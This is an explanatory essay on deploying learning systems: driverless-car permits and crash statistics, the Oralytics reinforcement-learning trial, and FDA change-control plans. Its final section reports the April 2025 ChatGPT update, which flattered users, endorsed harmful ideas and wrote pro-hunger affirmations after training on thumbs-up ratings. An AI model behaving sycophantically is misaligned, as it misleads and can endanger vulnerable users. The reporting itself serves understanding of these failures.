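BCOOLER could learn on a working cooling plant because engineers knew which temperatures were safe, and small violations did little harm. Nobody can specify a comparable safe range for driving in traffic, where a mistake can kill someone who never chose to ride in the car. Developers therefore keep the learning separate from the driving, and California allows their cars on its roads in stages.

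### Learning between versions

A driverless car normally runs a model that does not learn as it drives. The cars record traffic, engineers train a new version on the recordings and on simulated driving, and the company tests that version before installing it across the fleet. If a car brakes late for a cyclist on Monday, it will probably do the same on Tuesday, and so will every other car with the same software. Once engineers correct the fault, the company can update the whole fleet.

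Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the longest public record of working this way. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. It expands in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026) describes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It has also added riders gradually. In 2017 it invited families around Phoenix to ride with a safety driver, a trained employee ready to take the wheel. From 2020, anyone there could take a fully driverless ride. In San Francisco, employees took the first driverless rides in 2022, and the company dropped its waiting list in 2024.

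Each new version must meet acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the surrounding operations before release. Waymo sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In one simulated test, engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests are limited by the sim-to-real gap and by their reliance on past human crashes, which don't include mistakes only a computer would make.

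### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment (public use after testing). On 28 April 2026, the DMV announced stricter rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. According to Automotive Fleet, manufacturers must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase before moving on, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and must prepare a safety case.

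The required 50,000 miles is about four years' driving for one American. Covering that distance without an injury crash shows only, by the rule of three, that the injury crash rate is below about 60 per million miles. The human rate in Waymo's cities is 3.77, so a car could meet the requirement while having injury crashes many times as often as human drivers do. The mileage requirement can expose gross faults, but nearly all the evidence that the car is safe has to come from the safety case.

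The new rules also cover what happens after a manufacturer gets a permit. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours. Manufacturers must also report more of their system failures and immobilised vehicles, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). A separate law allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)). The Teamsters union is suing the DMV over the part of the new rules that allows driverless lorries, CBS News reports in *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

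### Withdrawing a stage

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, became a test of whether California could take back a permit. In August 2023, regulators allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet (Koopman, 2024).

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California, but it stopped driverless service across the country. In 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had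 given federal regulators a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis that December.

The state could withdraw a stage of the permit, but it took 22 days to do so. The smaller fleet exposed fewer people, but every car in it had the same fault. The regulator also needed an honest account from the company whose permit was at stake. A developer that expects to lose its whole business after one crash has a strong reason to hide the details.

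Waymo has since faced a narrower restriction, a ban from California freeways. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because its cars had driven into construction zones, and its June recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. It resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

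California's DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It still serves ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, so it has gone back a stage only on freeways. To resume driverless freeway trips, it must show that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

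This restriction harmed Waymo far less than the suspension harmed Cruise, and a milder measure is easier for a regulator to impose early. But it came after a failed repair. The DMV told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions introduced after similar ones in May. Any tests the repaired software passed did not adequately cover the closures it later met. Three cars entered the same closure, which shows how errors repeat across a fleet when a second car runs the same software and so is not an independent check on the first.

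Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 after Waymo's driverless cars passed school buses that had stopped for children, and Waymo issued a recall in December. The Austin school district reported further violations after the company had tried to correct the problem. The tests that a repaired version must pass before release should therefore include new examples of the failure, not only the incidents engineers used to make the repair.

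### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla sold driver-assistance software to many customers early and required each of them to supervise it as the safety driver. The cars send back selected recordings, the company trains new versions on them, and customers receive the updates wirelessly. Waymo gave a small fleet much more autonomy.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, for invited riders and with an employee in the passenger seat. It began offering some rides without the employee in January 2026. Its ride service around San Francisco started with a person in the driver's seat, because Tesla did not have California's driverless permits.

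Learning from customers gives Tesla far more real driving than Waymo can collect, but it also exposes far more people to its software's mistakes. Customers are a weaker safeguard than trained staff, since someone who has watched the software drive well for weeks may stop paying attention. Professionals can fail at this too, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver aboard. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog post in favour of moving fast, concedes that road testing with safety drivers has failed when companies did it badly. In October 2025, federal regulators began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

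Crash rates cannot yet be compared fairly. American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* by IIHS, an institute funded by car insurers.

### 275 million miles without a death

Deaths are too rare to measure in a short trial, even with good mileage data. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

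They used the calculation behind the rule of three, but solved it for distance. If F is the highest acceptable chance of a death in any one mile, the number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F)

With F = 0.0000000109, the top of the fraction is −2.996 and the bottom is almost exactly −F. Dividing gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

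Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and a regulator may want to know that they are better than human drivers, not merely no worse. Let λ_0 be the human death rate and λ_1 the lower rate the developer expects from its cars. The distance needed is then

n = λ_1 × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ_0 − λ_1))²

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer, λ_1 is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is about 11 billion. If they are only 5% safer, n is 215 billion, because the gap between the rates appears squared in the bottom of the fraction.

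| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulation and other tests followed by pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence arrived. The basic argument was not new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that they ignored two aerospace papers published almost 25 years before theirs.

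The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. That is a serious limitation for an adaptive system. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in the formula, but they combine many software releases. They also include a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit stopped traffic, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

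Less severe outcomes provide evidence sooner. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would put a single release below that rate. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance within weeks. A developer could therefore limit a new version to part of its fleet until the version had driven that far.

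### Waymo's crashes up to June 2026

Waymo's comparison covers crashes on ordinary streets that involved contact with one of its driverless cars, whoever was at fault. It includes crashes where the driverless car had stopped in the road, but not those where it was properly parked. The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals allow for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

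| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo's staff produced these figures, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal government, and anyone can download the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), their earlier version, covered 56.7 million miles and was published in a peer-reviewed journal.

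The main doubts concern the human benchmark. People don't report every minor injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and older cars. Koopman notes that alcohol or drugs play a part in 28% of road deaths, and that new cars have safety equipment that older ones lack. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly answers this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

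The improvement also varies by place. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles, so results in one city only roughly predict results in another. None of these cities gets much snow. More importantly, the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo has cited its low crash rates in disputes over its safety, but it can't use them to rebut the DMV's complaint about freeway construction zones.

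### RAND's case against waiting

If proving that driverless cars are safe takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, a regulator may have to allow them on the road before knowing exactly how safe they are. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and Groves argued that excessive caution could lead to more deaths than early release. They compared a policy that releases cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

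The researchers modeled 500 possible futures. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* describes the model's inputs, which include the growth of road travel, how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, and whether cars already sold can receive improvements. Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the futures over the short term, and waiting never saved more lives over the long term.

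RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In the first, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of travel after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of travel in 30 years, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first.

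That difference has two causes. The cars improve more slowly without public use, and buyers start replacing their old cars 20 years later. The second cause would remain even if public use did not improve the cars. In 2016, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* had gone further and suggested that cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall if early use improved them quickly enough.

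Waiting works about as well as early deployment only if the cars can improve rapidly without widespread use. *The Enemy of Good* considers this implausible, but Waymo's record suggests it is possible. Its cars have cut injury crashes by more than 75% after driving less than one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. Tesla's customers had supervised its software for billions of miles by early 2026, far more than Waymo had driven, yet Tesla began offering driverless rides to the public years after Waymo did. This is not a clean test, because the companies use different sensors and Tesla wants its software to work almost anywhere, but it does show that mileage alone is a poor predictor of progress.

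Some of Waymo's improvement may still have come from driving on public roads. A worked example on its website gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Subtracting those figures from the totals to June 2026 leaves 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, so the rate fell from 0.48 per million miles to 0.23. During that time, Waymo changed its mix of cities and may have revised its counting, and its engineers had newer models and computers. The fall is consistent with RAND's assumption, but larger public fleets may not have caused it.

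Under RAND's permissive policy, a regulator could not confirm before release that a car had reached the threshold, and might admit one that was worse than a human driver. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, also from RAND, showing that a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate takes about 51 billion miles. Strict policies have a similar problem. If a car's injury rate is 82% below the human rate, showing that it is at least 75% below takes roughly 56 million driverless miles by the same formula, and a closed track is unlikely to supply that many.

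This choice between general sale at 10% and general sale at near perfection leaves out the obvious compromise, a staged rollout. A developer can collect evidence about injuries from a few hundred cars and add more as the results improve. Kalra thought the right answer was probably between the two policies, because a backlash against one crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths. Cruise's collapse supports that concern, although the company's dishonesty did much of the damage. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor Nuro had influenced the work.

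### People who never agreed to take part

All these calculations count lives but leave out who bears the risk. Pedestrians have no chance to refuse it, unlike robotaxi passengers, who accept the company's terms. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a writer with a forthcoming book who compares road tests with drug trials and thinks regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with as many deaths.

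The comparison with drug trials is fair about monitoring but less fair about consent. Drug researchers can exclude anyone who refuses, but a city cannot clear its streets of people who object to driverless cars. Pedestrians do not consent to learner drivers either. A state licenses drivers on everyone's behalf, and it can license software in the same way if it has good reason to expect less harm.

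Reducing harm on average might not be enough. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, treats it as only the starting point. Koopman and Widen add that developers must avoid negligent driving and must not shift risk onto vulnerable people. If a new car saved ten passengers for every additional pedestrian it killed, total deaths would fall, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

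Waymo's figures for ordinary streets are reassuring about the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. People put at risk by its earliest driverless trials did not have that evidence, and people who share the road with other companies' robotaxis still don't. Road workers on a closed freeway also lack it, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. A regulator that accepts a risk on these people's behalf can at least require companies to report driverless mileage by road type as a condition of the permit.

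## Medical algorithms that learn during trials and devices that change by plan

People in a clinical trial have agreed to take part, unlike pedestrians near a driverless car, so researchers can let an adaptive agent learn from them while it is still being tested. The developers of Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, did this with an algorithm that learned when to send a message. AI medical devices sold in the United States generally run frozen models, and a few have a plan, agreed with the regulator, for replacing one version with the next.

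### A test bed made from toothbrush records

Each Oralytics participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushed, the algorithm decided whether the app should send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or news of a small prize. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that badly timed prompts can drive people to delete a health app, and then the algorithm can no longer help them or learn from them.

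The team wanted to compare algorithms in simulation first, but had little data to build a simulator from. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), an earlier study had recorded the brushing of 32 people for 28 days, which is fewer than 1,800 occasions at two a day. Because that study had sent no prompts, the team could tell from its records that somebody brushed badly in the evenings, but not whether a prompt would have helped. They had to make assumptions about the effect of prompts, with advice from dental and behavioural experts.

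Using many simulators can help guard against wrong assumptions, much as robot developers vary friction between simulations. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that the group behind Oralytics now recommends. Developers fit a simulator to old data, then create variants in which prompts work better or worse, people differ more from one another, or more data go missing. They tune each candidate algorithm across the variants and choose one by criteria they set beforehand.

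An important choice for Oralytics was whether to learn a separate policy for each person or one for everybody. A personal policy can eventually fit better, but it has only that person's 140 decisions to learn from. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pooled everyone's data because doing so produced more brushing in every variant. Ten people tried a pilot version in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days.

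Afterwards the team built a better simulator from the participants' own data and repeated the comparison. Pooling gave an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing per occasion, and separate policies gave 69.4. Pooling had also done better in the first simulators, but a difference of 0.3 seconds hardly matters.

### A new policy every Sunday

The algorithm's description of a participant had four parts: whether it was morning or evening, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Its reward was

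R = Q − C

where Q is the brushing that followed, measured in seconds and adjusted for quality, and C is a penalty for prompts that may make later ones less effective. C is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, C is ξ_1 for somebody who has been brushing well and has already had a fair number of prompts, plus ξ_2 for anybody who has had a great many.

Suppose, for illustration, that both penalties are 20 seconds. If a heavily prompted participant who brushes well gets another prompt and brushes for 120 seconds, the algorithm receives a reward of 80, compared with 120 for the same brushing without a prompt. It will therefore learn not to prompt this person unless a prompt adds more than 40 seconds of brushing. The penalties are necessary because the algorithm is a type of bandit, which treats each decision separately and would otherwise ignore the effect of today's prompt on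 next week.

The algorithm estimates the benefit of a prompt in situation s as

d(s) = β_1 × evening + β_2 × brushing + β_3 × prompts + β_4 × app + β_5

Every Sunday morning it used all the participants' data so far to recalculate which values of β were plausible. For the following week, it sent a prompt with probability

π(s) = average of ρ(d(s)) over the plausible values of β

where ρ is an S-shaped curve that rises from a fixed minimum to a fixed maximum. The usual method, Thompson sampling, has a sudden jump at zero instead of a curve. If a prompt makes no difference, chance will push the estimate slightly above or below zero, and the jump could turn that accident into very different policies in two runs of the same trial. The curve makes the result easier to replicate.

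A participant who stayed for the full ten weeks encountered about ten versions of the policy. Learning was slow for a machine. An engineering fault spoiled the records of seven people, and the other 72 supplied 10,080 decisions in ten months, about as many as BCOOLER collected from a cooling plant in one month.

### What the trial found

Trella and her co-authors examined the algorithm's estimates for 16 situations to find out whether it had learned anything. They reran the whole trial 500 times in the new simulator with the effect of prompts removed from the situation being examined, then checked whether the real estimates had moved further than they would by chance.

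The algorithm learned that evening prompts helped people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. It also learned that morning prompts did not help people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, got prompts often and used the app. A third result looked just as convincing at first. The estimated benefit of morning prompts for poor brushers who had received several climbed throughout the trial. But it climbed in much the same way when the trial was rerun in simulations where those prompts did nothing, so the rise alone was not good evidence that they worked.

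The simulator matched the trial's averages closely, but its predictions for single brushing sessions were typically off by 48 seconds. It also assumes that prompts never make someone brush less, a possibility the team dismissed as nonsensical. But an irritated participant might well brush less, and the developers could not discover this from a simulator that rules it out.

These findings do not establish that Oralytics improved participants' teeth, or that the learning algorithm worked better than a fixed timetable. The trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists a single group, so every participant had the learning algorithm. The algorithm sent prompts partly at random, so researchers can still compare occasions with and without a prompt. The team left that comparison to a separate analysis specified before the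 trial.

Later papers have mostly used the data to improve the design. The algorithm chose whether to send a prompt, but the prompt times were fixed, based on participants' own estimates of their habits. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) used recorded brushing times from 68 participants to test schedules that allow for irregular habits, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) used the trial's data to simulate timing that adapts as habits change.

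Vivek Shetty, a co-author of the Oralytics papers, is leading a randomised trial of a similar system with 230 people. It was due to start in January 2026 and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. Reinforcement learning will adjust the timing, frequency and content of the prompts, and the main outcome is the change in brushing over 19 weeks (Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*). The first simulations date from 2022, so it will have taken more than five years to get evidence about whether this kind of system works as a whole.

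### Safeguards for a policy nobody has tested

Each Sunday's policy went into use without having to pass a check first. The developers instead restricted what any policy could do. At worst, a policy could send an unwanted message or fail to send a useful one, and the curve ρ kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1.

Two related trials show how such limits work. HeartSteps encourages people to walk, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) gives its rule as

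h(p) = min{0.8, 0.2 + 1.6 × max(p − 0.5, 0)}

where p is the algorithm's probability that a suggestion will help and h is the probability of sending it. If p is 0.7, h is 0.52. Even when the algorithm is certain that a suggestion is useless, it sends one time in five, and when it is certain of a benefit it still holds back one time in five. MiWaves, which aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, has the same limits of 0.2 and 0.8, according to *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024).

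The limits serve a mainly scientific purpose, though they also protect participants from a policy that strongly favors the wrong action. An algorithm that always prompts poor brushers leaves no record of what they do without prompts. Importance weighting, the method for judging a new policy on old records, also needs records both with and without prompts. A minimum probability of 0.2 caps the weight of any single decision at 5, while a minimum of 0.01 would allow weights of up to 100.

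Collecting this evidence means sending participants some prompts that don't help them and withholding some that would. If the probability of a prompt is kept between 0.2 and 0.8, then over 140 decisions somebody who benefits from no prompts will still receive at least 28 on average, and somebody who benefits from all of them will miss at least 28. That is acceptable for toothbrushing reminders, but hardly for insulin.

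In case of breakdowns, Oralytics also prepared a schedule of prompts every morning for each person's remaining days, so the phone could carry on without new instructions. The schedule used up-to-date information for the first day, best guesses for the rest of the first two weeks, and a coin toss for each decision after that. If the system could not produce a schedule, it used a coin toss for every decision. It stored faulty data but did not learn from them.

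The fallback proved necessary when the algorithm's server failed for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 people, and for two more in January 2024, affecting 24. A coin toss suited this trial as a fallback because either action was harmless and random prompts with a known probability are useful evidence, but it would be reckless for most treatments.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team monitored for faults. They graded faults red if they threatened participants' experience or the scientific data, yellow if they only stopped the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green if they only needed to be documented for later analysis. Automatic emails reported faults, and staff checked every day that no participant was getting too many or too few prompts.

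*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learning itself never triggered a red alert in Oralytics or MiWaves, and that the problems came from the surrounding software. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that few participants had any prompts scheduled, because another program had not waited long enough for the algorithm's output and had sent out blank schedules. As enrolment grew, the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a limit that had not been reached with fewer participants. In MiWaves, the researchers removed some fraudulent participants on the first day without passing the change on to the algorithm, and one person received a decision meant for another. A simulator of brushing or cannabis use would not have revealed these faults, because it models only participants'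 behaviour.

### A fixed rule for changing

Scientists want to say exactly what treatment a trial tested, which is hard if the treatment changes every week. The Oralytics team registered the learning rule in advance and let only its results, the β values, change. The list of facts about each participant, the reward and the Sunday timetable stayed the same. Another team could therefore repeat the procedure, although its algorithm might finish with a different policy.

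This arrangement lets developers correct plain errors during a trial, but improvements to the learning method have to wait for the next one. MiWaves had a bug that made the algorithm use the wrong time of day, and its developers fixed it during the trial and recorded the new version. If developers had discovered in the third week that the reward was badly designed, however, they could not have replaced it without undermining the trial. Such a system therefore updates its policy weekly, while other improvements take years.

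Pooling speeds up learning because each participant benefits from the others' experience, but one person's brushing then affects the prompts another person gets. Standard statistical methods assume that participants are independent, and Gazi and colleagues describe how pooling complicates the later analysis.

The records must also show the data the algorithm used at the time of each decision. In one HeartSteps trial, step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm used estimates. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, and researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made those decisions. The Oralytics team kept the data, probabilities and random seeds, and could reproduce every update.

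### From locked algorithms to planned changes

In April 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper that distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive one changes with use through a defined learning process, so it might give a different result for the same scan a month later. Until then, the FDA had typically authorised locked algorithms, and manufacturers had to apply again to make significant changes to them.

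The paper proposed that a manufacturer could instead describe its future changes in the original application. According to Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, this was the FDA's first reference to what the agency now calls a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

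A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will make and test each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, a new intended use or unlimited replacement of the model. The European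 Union's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes a provider has defined in advance.

### One update to a lung scanner's software

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise a serious scarring disease of the lungs, is an example of a device that changes by plan. The first version, which the FDA authorised in 2024, used only a CT scan, a detailed three-dimensional X-ray. The second version adds a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If these are missing, the program reverts to the first version.

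*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 past patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, but the plan had fixed the tests beforehand. The new version had to detect clearly more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly identify more than 80% of those without it. It also had to be non-inferior to the old version, meaning the statistics had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure.

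| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version passed, but it made only three more correct detections and three more correct clearances than the old one, too few to prove that it is better. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases in patients whose lung capacity was still good.

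The margin of 10 points is generous. If the new version had detected three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have been −9.1 to +1.2, and the version would still have counted as non-inferior. It would probably have failed the separate 30% requirement. A plan needs a fixed minimum like this as well as a comparison, because otherwise each update in a series could lose a few points against its predecessor and still pass. Reusing the same 300 patients for every update would also raise the chance of wrongly approving one.

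This plan and the Oralytics trial control change in nearly opposite ways.

| | Oralytics | Fibresolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The probability of a prompt in each situation | The diagnostic model |
| How often | Weekly | One update about two years after authorisation |
| Test before use | None of the new policy's performance | Fixed pass marks on 300 past patients |
| Likely harm from a bad version | Annoying or missing reminders | Missed or false diagnoses |

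The last row largely justifies the others. It would be indefensible to make untested changes to a diagnostic program every week, while a two-year wait would be unreasonable for a reminder.

### Few plans and no known continual learner

Manufacturers have made little use of the new route. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Dabek and colleagues, who conducted the study, found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, but could not identify what was deterring other manufacturers. One likely obstacle is that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before the device has been used with many patients.

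Only 72% of the public accounts of these plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts above and a way of notifying users. Hospitals need that information because a familiar program may behave differently after an update.

There is no public evidence that any authorised device learns continually from the patients it serves. A device can have a change plan without doing so, as Fibresolve does with its frozen model. In principle, a manufacturer could include automatic updates in a plan, but it would have to specify tests that software could run and evaluate without supervision. For many devices, it would also lack a good baseline. Hayes (2025) reports that only 505 of 903 AI devices in one study (55.9%) had clinical performance studies when the FDA cleared them.

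### What other products could copy

Some of these methods can be used without a hospital or regulator. Any developer of a continual learner can fix the learning rule in advance, limit how strongly the agent may favour one action, keep records that let others reproduce its decisions, and prepare a fallback. Developers of frozen models can write down the pass marks for an update before they see its results. BlenderBot 3's researchers promised to release a new model only if it was satisfactory, and under a change plan they would have had to define "satisfactory".

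Consent is harder to copy, because Oralytics participants agreed to ten weeks of sensor data collection after an ethics board had approved the study, whereas most people accept an app's terms without reading them. Recruitment also helped protect the algorithm from learning from false data, since clinics enrolled real patients in person. Sensor data on brushing is also harder to fake than a thumbs-up rating. MiWaves, which recruited through social media, had fraudulent participants on its first day. But Oralytics excluded people without home Wi-Fi or a settled living situation, who may need dental help most and may respond differently to prompts.

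A defined outcome matters even more for learning speed. Brushing time is measured in seconds twice a day and means roughly the same thing for everyone. A general chatbot has no comparable measure of whether it helped, and the ratings that are easy to collect may reward the wrong behaviour. Without such a measure, a developer cannot say in advance what would count as a failed update, and more frequent updates only move the system toward the wrong target faster.

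People outside the development team can also stop a trial, including ethics boards and, in many trials, safety monitoring boards. A company could give an independent group similar authority, but the group would need access to the records, and its members could not depend on the product team for their positions. A daily check by staff may be enough for an agent that sends reminders. If an agent can give medical advice or spend money, an outside body should have to approve any expansion of its powers, because the people who built it will usually be the most eager to proceed.

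## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A chatbot's developer may rely on users' ratings when it has no measure as clear as seconds of brushing. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed harmful ideas, and the company began withdrawing it after four days. OpenAI had trained the model privately, frozen it and put it through four kinds of review, so the model had not picked up these habits during use.

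### From release to withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update, a new version of its default model GPT-4o, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, users' complaints and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. Late that night, it tried to reduce the model's flattery by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

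*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

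### How approval became flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this would be useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

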